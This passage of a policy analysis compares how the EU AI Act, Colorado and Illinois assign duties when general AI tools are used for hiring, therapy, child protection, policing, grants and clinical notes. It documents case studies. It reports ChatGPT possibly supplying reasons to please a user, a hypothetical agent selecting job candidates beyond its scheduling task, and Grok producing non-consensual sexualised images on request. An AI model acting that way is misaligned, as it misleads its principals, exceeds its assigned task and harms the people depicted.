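| Data | Checks the data it enters | Uses training and test data of adequate quality |
| Logs | Keeps those it controls | Builds in logging and keeps the logs it controls |
| Risk | Monitors use and reports problems | Runs a risk management system for the system's whole life |
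| Before first use or sale | Informs workers; some deployers assess effects on rights | Prepares technical documentation, assesses conformity, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system |

The duties of a hiring software provider are somewhat lighter than they appear. Among Annex III systems, the European Union plans to designate outside assessors only for biometric ones, so the provider of a hiring tool checks its own compliance. The amendment also lets small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies use a simplified form for technical documentation. These companies can scale their quality management to their size, as long as they maintain the required level of protection.

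These concessions reduce the paperwork but do not give an employer access to the model. An employer that has become a provider has to account for training data it has never seen and behaviour it cannot correct. The original provider normally has to help, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that overlooks such an exclusion could take on a provider's duties without a right to that help.

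### Recruiting tools, office assistants and exams

In CERRE's clearest example, a company builds a recruiting tool on a licensed general chat system that its provider has not put on the market as high-risk. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt through an API, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose to recruitment, even though the underlying model is the same and the company may have written only a prompt and some connecting software.

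When a company instead licenses the chat system as an assistant for all its employees, CERRE finds it unclear whether the HR staff's use of it makes the company a provider. In CERRE's example, the HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to systematically compare the candidates' skills, experience and degrees.

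One doubt is whether the staff are using the assistant for recruitment in the Act's sense. A summary leaves the judgement to the recruiter, although it may omit a qualification that would have earned someone an interview. Comparing applicants is closer to what purpose-built hiring software does, and it often involves evaluating their suitability for a job, which counts as profiling and rules out the exemption for minor tasks.

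It is also unclear whether anyone has changed the assistant's purpose. The company has arguably given it a new purpose if the head of HR instructs staff to compare all candidates this way, but it is hard to say that the company has modified anything if three recruiters start doing it without telling anyone. CERRE asks the Commission to address cases like this, where staff gradually start using a system for a high-risk purpose in their everyday work.

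In the university example, teachers use the chat system to draft assignments and exam exercises from their course materials and to write sample solutions. They then grade the students' answers by hand against those solutions. CERRE again finds the answer uncertain, because it is unclear how closely this work is connected to the educational uses in Annex III.

The university has a better case than the employer for staying out of the high-risk tier. The assistant does not process students' answers or evaluate anyone. A wrong sample solution could still make every student who answered correctly lose marks, but a lecturer can check one solution before marking begins, which is much easier than checking forty summaries against forty CVs. If the assistant graded the answers, the university would clearly be using it for a purpose listed in Annex III.

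### When an agent changes its own task

In CERRE's final variation, the provider of the chat system turns it into an agent by adding the ability to plan and use other software, and a company connects the agent to its information systems. The agent may then contribute to a high-risk purpose, although nobody deployed it for that.

A manager might ask an agent to organise next week's interviews. If there are twelve applicants and only five free slots, the agent could choose which five to invite. It would then be selecting job candidates, although the manager only wanted help with scheduling.

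According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps classify the agent when someone has given it such a purpose, but in the interview example it leaves open who changed the purpose. The provider made the agent capable of acting alone, the company gave it access to the applications, and the manager assigned a harmless task. CERRE considers the rule on changes of purpose "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

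The company is probably in the best position to prevent this mistake. It can limit the agent's access to applicants' files or require a person to approve the invitations. These precautions resemble a deployer's duties. The company can take them without documenting how someone else trained the model, so making it a provider would be a poor way to require them.

The Commission could clarify some of these cases in its guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain (the companies that supply, adapt and use an AI system). The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of planned documents, which includes these guidelines and separate ones on substantial modification. In December 2025, the Commission said that it would develop several sets of guidelines in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines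 to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*. In June 2026, CERRE still described the value-chain guidelines as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December.

The July amendment requires guidelines on applying Articles 25 and 26 but sets no date for publishing them. With about a year until the Annex III duties start, employers therefore have no official answer on the HR assistant, the exam solutions or the agent.

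### Where to set the threshold

CERRE worries that a low threshold for what counts as changing a system's purpose would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although CERRE states that these companies bear no responsibility for its contents. Microsoft sells a general office assistant, Copilot, and would benefit if customers could use it in HR without taking on a provider's duties. The concern is still reasonable, because the burden would fall mainly on employers.

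Suppose the office manager of a thirty-person firm asks an assistant to compare two applicants. If that one comparison changed the assistant's purpose, the firm would need a risk management system and technical documentation for a model it cannot inspect. The firm might ignore the rule, never learn of it, or ban the assistant from hiring work, which would protect applicants from unreliable rankings but also rule out harmless help with scheduling or job advertisements.

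Enforcement would be difficult because few people outside the firm would know about the comparison. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require a company that changes a system to notify the original provider. A provider with many customers may be unable to monitor how each one uses its system. The firm should register as a provider in the EU database, but it would do so only if it understood the rule.

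A high threshold would spare the office manager. But if a change of purpose required a purpose-built recruiting tool, HR staff could compare hundreds of candidates with a general assistant without making it high-risk. The employer would have no provider duties, but also no duties under Article 26, which applies only to high-risk systems. The AI Act would not require the employer to tell the candidates about the AI use, keep logs or assign anyone to oversee the comparisons. Data protection law would still apply, but it does not replace all of these duties.

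The rule's most serious flaw is that an employer using a general assistant can go straight from very light duties to the full duties of a provider when its use crosses the high-risk threshold. The Act has a moderate set of duties in between that an employer could realistically fulfil, but this employer gets that set only if the assistant was already high-risk when the employer acquired it.

The rule may also discourage careful use. An employer that writes a standard prompt, tests it and tells staff when to use it creates good evidence that the assistant has a new purpose. There is much less evidence when every recruiter improvises, although applicants are then probably at greater risk.

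The rule is easiest to justify for a company that builds and sells a recruiting tool. The company chose the high-stakes use, profits from it, and can test the tool with its own prompts and realistic CVs. If it could avoid the provider's duties because someone else trained the model, almost nobody would be responsible for the finished tool. The rule also gives employers a reason to buy purpose-built software from a provider that has done the required work.

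These arguments apply much less to an employer that only uses an assistant it has bought. A better division would reserve provider duties for organisations that build or sell a tool for a listed use, and apply deployer duties to any organisation that uses AI for such a purpose, whatever the system's tier. The thirty-person firm would then have to tell the two applicants about the comparison and have a competent person check it, but it would not have to document the model. Legislators would still have to decide how much influence on a decision triggers the deployer duties, but a mistake about the threshold would burden employers less.

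Changing deployers' duties would not help people who use an assistant at home, because the amended Act still exempts purely personal use (version marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Without this exemption, a parent who asked about a child's fever might have to keep logs for six months. The exemption is sensible, but it means there is no deployer to check the answer the parent gets.

### Colorado's rules on decisions

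Colorado's new AI law is closer to this division because it covers the use of technology in important decisions. The state's first law, passed in 2024, regulated "high-risk" AI systems but never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). For employers, these can include decisions about hiring, promotion, pay and performance management, according to the law firm Proskauer. The law also requires disclosures about adverse outcomes, which Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*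 (2026) defines as decisions that materially reduce someone's access to an opportunity or service, or leave them with a materially worse price, salary or other term.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required organisations to run risk management programmes for high-risk systems. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the replacement as focusing on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Morrison Foerster (2026) point out that the replacement removes several of the earlier duties but still applies broadly to consequential decisions.

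Under a test of material influence, a recruiter's shortlist could matter even if the recruiter made it with a general chat assistant. How the recruiter used the answer would matter more than how the assistant was marketed. Whether the law covers a particular chat tool depends on the law's definition of automated decision-making technology, and an occasional request for a summary would be a much harder case than a ranked shortlist.

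Colorado's test of material influence is no more precise than the European one. A CV summary may influence a hiring decision materially, slightly or not at all, and an employer may not know which. But a Colorado employer that assumes the influence is material, to be safe, has to give a notice, keep a record or arrange a review, while an equally cautious employer in the EU might conclude that it had become the provider of a high-risk system.

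The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. Colorado's attorney general has to adopt rules first. Skadden treats finishing the rules as a condition for the law starting on time, while Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* gives January as both the start date and the deadline for the rules. The AI company xAI has also challenged the law in court. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported in June 2026 that enforcement was on hold until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and that xAI would not have to file that request until the state had finished its rules.

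### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

A narrower Illinois law, *Public Act 104-0054*, has restricted AI in therapy and psychotherapy since 1 August 2025. It binds licensed therapists whatever tool they use. A therapist may use AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as preparing therapy notes. The therapist remains fully responsible for the output.

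A therapist must not let AI:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate with clients therapeutically
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Suppose a therapist pastes notes into a general chat assistant and asks for a treatment plan. The therapist may use the plan after reviewing and approving it, but may not ask the assistant to work out from the notes whether the client is depressed, or let it answer the client's distressed messages. The same limits would apply to software built for therapists, so nobody has to decide whether the therapist has changed the assistant's intended purpose.

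Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), if a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support, the client must receive written notice and consent to the use. Accepting general terms of service does not count as consent. The state regulator, IDFPR (2025), can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000. The Act bases each fine on the degree of harm and the circumstances, so severity affects the penalty after an error occurs. The Act listed no amendments as of the end of 2025.

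The law is less clear about companies that offer chat assistants directly to the public. It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or otherwise offer therapy, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company that advertises an "AI therapist" without such a professional clearly violates this rule. But the law does not mention general chat assistants, which people may use for emotional support even though their developers do not sell them as therapy.

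The law defines therapy to include services provided to improve someone's mental health, which is broad enough to support an argument against some of these assistants. But "therapeutic communication" has to take place in a clinical or professional setting, and the law exempts public self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy. A developer could argue that its assistant qualifies for this exemption, although a conversation about one person's grief is much more personal than a self-help book. Much still depends on how these companies describe their products.

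The three laws differ mainly in what brings a professional user under them.

| Law | When the user has duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | The system is high-risk | Oversight, monitoring, logs and notices | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | The user makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose | The full duties of a provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
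| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | Notices, records and human review | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's therapy law | A licensed therapist uses AI in therapy | Limits on tasks, full responsibility and sometimes consent | August 2025 |

The American laws make it easier to impose duties on professionals who use a general tool, but they do little to establish whether the tool works well. A Colorado employer can notify every applicant and still use an assistant that ranks them badly. An Illinois therapist can approve a treatment plan without noticing an error in it. Testing the assistant for these uses would require its provider's cooperation, because small employers and therapists in private practice lack the data and staff to do it properly.

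Both states also depend on professionals disclosing which AI tools they used. An applicant who never learns that a chat assistant was used is unlikely to complain, and a client may not know that a treatment plan started as an assistant's draft. Illinois can investigate without a complaint, but an investigator would first need some reason to look at a particular therapist's records.

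## Documented cases of general tools in high-stakes work

Regulators, courts and doctors have documented several cases in which people relied on a general chat assistant for high-stakes work. Five of them happened outside the EU, so the AI Act can be applied to them only hypothetically. This means assuming that the high-risk duties were already in force, then asking whether the use would have been high-risk, who would have owed the duties, and whether those duties would have prevented the harm. The sixth case, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, led to a change in the Act.

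In some of these cases, the rules put a tool in a lighter tier than its use warranted. In others, people relied on an output without the checks they should apply to any source, including a web page or a junior colleague's draft. A stricter tier would fix the misclassification, but it would help with poor supervision only if its duties made people check more carefully.

### A child protection report in Victoria

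In 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The court had to decide how to protect a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences. OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a general assistant, not as a tool for assessing risks to children. The worker said ChatGPT saved time and made the writing more professional.

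The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes a contradiction in the worker's report. One passage recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage counted the same doll among the parents' strengths because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The worker did not correct this, and the team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week later, a lawyer for the department read it on the day of a hearing and suspected that ChatGPT had been used because of the odd language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The error did not change any decision about the child.

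The information commissioner wrote that it was "difficult to imagine a higher-risk use case than child protection". Yet Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, has no heading for it. The justice heading covers AI intended for courts or for people acting on their behalf, whereas a child protection department comes to court as an applicant. The law enforcement heading includes AI that assesses someone's risk of becoming a crime victim, but only when it is used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. A lawyer might argue that the heading on essential public services applies, though it is mainly about eligibility for benefits and services. If that argument failed, a European department in the same position would have no high-risk duties, because Annex III does not list child protection.

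Those duties probably would not have caught the error. The most relevant one for a deployer is oversight by competent people, and this department already had a manager who read and approved the report. Training might have helped more. The department had given staff no specific guidance on such tools, although the worker's colleagues had known about the ChatGPT use for three or four months. The department could not have kept logs, because an employer cannot see what staff type into their own ChatGPT accounts.

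The case was therefore mainly a failure of supervision, and Victoria dealt with it under privacy law, without a risk tier. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner found that the department had not taken reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. It also found, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and other personal details into ChatGPT, although the worker denied this. The regulator considered the risks too great for policy and guidance alone, so it ordered the department to block ChatGPT and 14 similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026. Other staff could keep using the tools under the department's new guidance, so the order worked much like a small risk tier based on the user's job instead of the product.

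### False police claims about football fans

In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, advised excluding supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The group relied heavily on West Midlands Police. In a written report for a later meeting, the force mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. The mistake came from Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that someone in the force used as a search tool.

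The force took months to admit this. According to the Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Chief Constable Craig Guildford in December attributed the error to "social media scraping", and in January to a Google search. He also told the committee that the force did not use AI. Another interviewee had told police inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination", and Guildford corrected his evidence on 12 January 2026. The committee later saw evidence that Copilot had been used without authorisation and that Guildford was initially unaware of its use.

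Accounts differ on how much Copilot contributed to the ban. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, blames the ban on the false information. The dates don't support this for the claim about the West Ham match, which Cooke's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) places in a report of 24 October, eight days after the group had decided on the ban. But the Home Affairs Committee found that an AI search had also supplied some of the questionable claims in a police letter of 10 October, before the decision. Copilot may therefore have contributed to the ban through claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam.

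Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, compared the force's written claims with Dutch reports and interviews.

| Police claim | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi Tel Aviv played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
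| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports contained one report of an assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Neither inquiry specifies which of the Amsterdam claims came from Copilot, but people clearly made some of the mistakes. Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders said that when they mentioned that number to the force, they were talking about a match in Paris.

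This was a failure of supervision, and an unreliable website could also have exposed it. Some material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. The Home Affairs Committee found that the force had not done "even basic due diligence".

In the EU, the search would probably not have been high-risk. The law enforcement heading in Annex III covers uses such as assessing individuals or the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, not looking up a club's past matches. If the search had been high-risk, the force would have had a deployer's duties, including assigning a trained person to oversee it. But its leaders did not know about the search, so they could hardly have done so.

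The force apologised and suspended its use of Copilot, according to the OECD. In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that Guildford, who had since left the force, was under investigation over the ban, along with three officers and a staff member (*IOPC update on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporter ban investigation*, 2026).

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In March 2025, two employees of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, began reviewing grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The endowment's staff had already rated the grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. One of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to look for DEI in the grants that staff had marked "N/A".

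The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) described in an opinion of 7 May how Fox used ChatGPT to review grants. He gave it the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be "Yes" or "No" with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered "Yes" for a plan to digitise books with movable flaps, with the explanation that the project was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

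The court suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. This is plausible, but the opinion cites no test of it. The wording of the question explains many of the answers well enough, since most humanities projects relate to some group's culture or identity. But it does not explain the answer about plastics, which gives no connection to DEI.

Fox added the answers to the lists he gave Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who did not know the answers came from ChatGPT. McDonald objected that some of the rationales showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation to spare those grants. DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants.

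The use of ChatGPT came to light only through lawsuits by scholarly organisations and authors. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After the court ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more, which described the use of ChatGPT. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the judge granted summary judgment against the government and permanently barred it from enforcing the terminations.

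If a European agency had done the same, its system would probably not have counted as high-risk, because Annex III covers decisions on essential public benefits and services, and a research grant is hard to fit into that category. A duty of human oversight would also have achieved little, because McDonald reviewed the results but lacked the power to act on his objections. The failure was mainly in supervision and authority. Before he turned to ChatGPT, Fox had already used keywords such as "tribal" and "melting pot" to sort grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He could probably have cancelled many of the same projects with the keywords alone.

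However, if the Act's rule that people must be told when high-risk AI is used in decisions had applied, individual scholars would have learned about the use of ChatGPT from the agency instead of having to uncover it in court. They would still have lost their grants, but they could have challenged the reasons sooner.

### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The clearest failure of classification occurred at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. It gives staff two general chat tools for work that may involve patient information: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A VA official said neither was "purpose-built" for clinical work. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that staff used both for such work anyway. Of the 135 prompts in an app where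 staff shared useful ones, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes.

US federal agencies have their own "high-impact" risk tier for the AI they use. It covers uses where the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health and safety. The agency must test a tool in this tier before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. The VA put Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes, in this tier. It did not include the two chat tools, although most of the clinical prompts that staff shared were for similar work.

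VA leaders defended this by comparing the chat tools to search engines and stressing users' responsibility. The inspector general rejected the comparison because chat tools write new content, such as entries in patients' records, rather than finding links to pages. The leaders could not claim to be unaware of the clinical use, because the VA was running training sessions on it. They were also following White House guidance to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, but it also required safeguards in proportion to the risk.

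The VA put the scribe in the high tier but left the chat tools out. The scribe's placement is defensible because errors in notes can affect later treatment, although a clinician can correct a draft and a note is not always the main basis for a decision. The VA Office of Inspector General cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%. The researchers considered 44% of the hallucinations major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, so the rate of major hallucinations was about 0.7%. The AI also omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of these omissions were major. These rates are only a rough guide, because the study did not test the VA's tools and the results depended on the prompts.

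The inspectors had also used Copilot Chat, to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They considered this use outside the high-impact tier because they checked the output and did not use it as the principal basis for decisions. This distinction is reasonable, and it shows that the same product can be in the tier for one task and outside it for another. The VA's mistake was to classify the chat tools without considering the clinical tasks its staff used them for.

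The review did not document harm to patients, but the VA had no reliable way to detect it. Its safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, had no category for AI. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. Staff also could not identify which medical records a chat tool had helped to write, so they could not check them afterward.

The EU's tiers might have missed this use too. Writing clinical notes is not listed in Annex III, and software that only drafts them may not be a medical device. If the tools had been classified as high-risk, the VA would have had a provider's duties for VA GPT and a deployer's duties for Copilot Chat. Testing and monitoring would have addressed the weaknesses the inspectors found, though it is unknown whether they would have prevented an injury. The VA accepted the inspector general's three recommendations, one only in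 principle, and aims to carry them out by April 2027. It will define which clinical uses are permitted and apply quality checks to general tools in clinical work.

### Bromide instead of table salt

A 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of salt wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that he arrived at an emergency department with hallucinations, claiming his neighbour was poisoning him.

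A man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide after using ChatGPT developed bromism, a rare condition caused by too much bromide. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in hospital, according to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*. He told his doctors about ChatGPT once his psychosis was under control, and they published the case in August 2025.

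The doctors never saw the conversation, so the evidence about ChatGPT's role is weak. They could only guess which version the patient had used. Bromide would be a dangerously wrong answer if he had asked what to eat instead of salt, but a sensible one if he had asked what can replace chloride and the question concerned disinfecting a pool. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) also says that news headlines sensationalised a less dramatic case report.

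No employer or doctor supervised the man's use of ChatGPT. Because his use was personal, he would not have been a deployer under the AI Act, and Annex III does not list diet advice. Unless OpenAI had sold ChatGPT for a medical purpose, the high-risk tier would probably not have applied to anyone.

If ChatGPT had been classified as high-risk, OpenAI would have had to consider foreseeable misuse in its risk management. A tester could easily ask for substitutes for common foods and check the answers for poisons, but only if the tester thought to do so. It would also help if the assistant asked what the substitute was for, and OpenAI says it has since trained newer models to ask such questions. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded to questions about the case by pointing to its terms of service, which are unlikely to help a person who thinks he is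 asking about salt.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, Elon Musk's general-purpose chatbot, created sexualised images of people without their consent at users' request, and controversy over the images began in late 2025. The harm came from Grok doing what users asked, whereas in the other cases people trusted wrong answers. The victims and the public could see the harm directly, so nobody needed an audit to discover it.

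Before the 2026 amendment, the AI Act offered little protection because its tiers misclassified image generation. Annex III does not list making pictures as a high-risk use, so Grok's provider had no duty to consider foreseeable misuse. The transparency rules would have required a provider to mark the images as artificial, but a fake nude can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake.

The amendment did add a ban on nudification apps. TNW's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces lawmakers' demand for the ban to the Grok scandal and reports that the European Parliament made it a condition of the deal. Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, and Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) also links it to outrage over Grok. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's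 *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems sold for making such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, and it has a separate rule for deployers. The safety requirement matters most for a general tool like Grok, because its provider can truthfully say that the tool has many other purposes. According to TNW, the negotiators exempted developers with effective safeguards to spare general-purpose models that already filter such images.

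The provider can't avoid the ban by forbidding these images in its terms of service, although it can take an assistant out of the high-risk tier by consistently excluding high-risk uses. The ban also applies to the provider when the user is a private person at home, but any penalty for that user has to come from other laws.

The same approach would be hard to extend to the other cases. A provider can recognise a request to undress a person in a photograph without knowing much about the user. It cannot see whether the person pictured consented, but it can refuse all such requests with little effect on other users. A made-up football match or a misleading sentence in a court report looks like any other text, and a provider that could reliably recognise such errors would not need to ban them.

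If the ban had applied in 2025, Grok's provider would have had to add adequate safeguards or stop offering the function in the EU. Either step would probably have prevented many of the images, although determined users often find ways around filters. The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

### How common unapproved use is

These cases are almost no help in estimating how often people use general tools for high-stakes work, because good answers usually leave no public record, unlike errors that lead to an inquiry. For example, nobody can tell from one case of bromism what share of the people who ask ChatGPT about health are harmed or helped.

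The department in the Victorian investigation checked its computer logs for July to December 2023 and found that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees, or about 13%, had opened the ChatGPT website. It had neither approved nor prohibited the tool. The logs do not show what the employees typed, so some may only have been curious. They also leave out use on personal phones. In April 2024, the department emailed these employees to ask for examples of constructive and safe use. Only ten replied, with uses such as translation and writing documents.

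The department also reviewed 796 cases handled by the child protection worker's unit over a year, and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. This proportion is not a reliable estimate for child protection in general, because the department chose the unit after catching one of its members using ChatGPT. The signs included American spelling, overly positive language and unusually sophisticated wording, which people can also produce without ChatGPT. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from generally weak practice in the unit. They found no other case in which the suspected use had the same potential to distort the assessment of a child's risk.

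Their difficulty also shows why it is hard to know what would have happened without the tool. A hurried worker might have written a poor report unaided, and West Midlands Police made several serious mistakes that no inquiry has attributed to Copilot. ChatGPT may also have made some of the other 99 cases clearer, but the reviewers were looking only for problems.

Better estimates would require a random sample of work done with and without these tools, including work that nobody complained about. The VA Office of Inspector General found that the VA had no way to measure how widely staff used chat tools for clinical care, even though it supplies the tools and holds the medical records that could be sampled.

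## Treating the model as a component

A legislature could apply risk tiers only to finished products and treat the general-purpose model as a component. A company that makes a children's dosing tool would have high-tier duties, and the model's supplier would have to give it the information it needs to fulfil them. A company that used the same model to write greeting cards would need much less information.

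Manufacturers of cars and medical devices already work this way, because they also buy parts that can go into trivial and critical products.

### A chip designed before the car

A car can contain the same microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, in its interior lights and its steering. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, assigns risk levels to hazards in the vehicle, not to the chip. Engineers rate each hazard by how severely it could injure people, how often the driving situation occurs and how easily the driver could stay in control. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, though interior lights may not need a level. The chip must meet the level of the function it performs.

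A supplier often designs a chip before knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about the vehicle, designs the chip to fit them and gives buyers a written list of those assumptions. The integrator, the company that builds the chip into a vehicle system, must check that each assumption holds in its own design.

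Suppose a chip needs 50 milliseconds to detect that it has frozen and restart, and the supplier assumes that no vehicle function needs a faster recovery. (These figures are invented.) A company building power steering calculates that the car could swerve if the chip is frozen for 20 milliseconds. It can add a faster monitoring circuit, ask the supplier to change the chip, or buy a different one. The company that makes the interior lights can use the chip as it is, because a brief flicker would hurt nobody.

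The supplier did not have to foresee the steering system, as long as it stated its assumption clearly enough for the integrator to notice the mismatch. Similarly, a model developer could state that it had tested answers about drug doses only for adults. The maker of a children's dosing tool would then know that it had to test the answers for children.

### Software that nobody wrote for medicine

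IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, covers components whose suppliers may provide no safety information. Its category "software of unknown provenance" includes generally available software not developed for medical devices and older software without adequate development records. The device maker may use such software but has to manage the risks itself.

Suppose the dosing company uses a free software library to convert a child's weight from pounds to kilograms. Under the standard as amended in 2015, the company's duties depend on how badly a software failure could hurt someone. A wrong dose could cause serious injury, so the company would have to:

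1. record the library's name, manufacturer and exact version
2. specify what the library must do in the tool, and what hardware and software it needs
3. check the published list of the library's known faults for any that could endanger a patient
4. work out what would happen if the library returned a wrong weight, and add protection, such as an upper limit on the dose
5. assess each new version before using it

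The library's author does not have to do any of this. The method works because the library stays the same until the company replaces it, and because a tester can easily check whether it converts pounds correctly.

A general-purpose model seems to fit the definition of software of unknown provenance, since it is generally available and its developer usually did not build it for medical devices. But a model has no complete list of known faults. If the dosing company uses the model through an API, the developer may also change or withdraw it before the company has assessed the new version.

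### What EU suppliers must share

The AI Act gives suppliers a larger role than IEC 62304 does. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required providers of general-purpose models to inform companies that intend to build those models into AI systems. The information must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include:

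- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the types of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider curated it

Annex XII does not require the model provider to disclose error rates in particular uses. The dosing company could learn how much text the model accepts without learning how often it confuses milligrams with millilitres. The company could argue that the provider's general duty to explain the model's limitations covers such errors, but this would help only if the provider had looked for them.

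Article 25 will require more detail once the high-risk duties start. Under its second paragraph, an original provider must help a company that has turned the provider's system into a high-risk one. In the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk, this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information on "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. A list of failure modes would be the closest equivalent to the chip supplier's list of assumptions.

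Article 25(4) is broader and requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI system, model, tool or other component in it to sign a written agreement on the necessary information, access and help. The 2026 amendment added AI models explicitly to this list. In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to model providers and make breaches punishable. Article 25 itself sets no penalty, so any fine would have to come from another part of the Act.

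### When the supplier has excluded high-risk use

The duties differ most when a supplier has told customers not to use its product for high-risk purposes.

| Duty | Who must be informed | Effect of excluding high-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | Companies building the model into an AI system | None; the exclusion becomes part of the information supplied |
| Article 25(2) | The new provider of a system that has become high-risk | The original provider need not cooperate |
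| Article 25(4) | The provider of a high-risk system that contains the component | Unclear |

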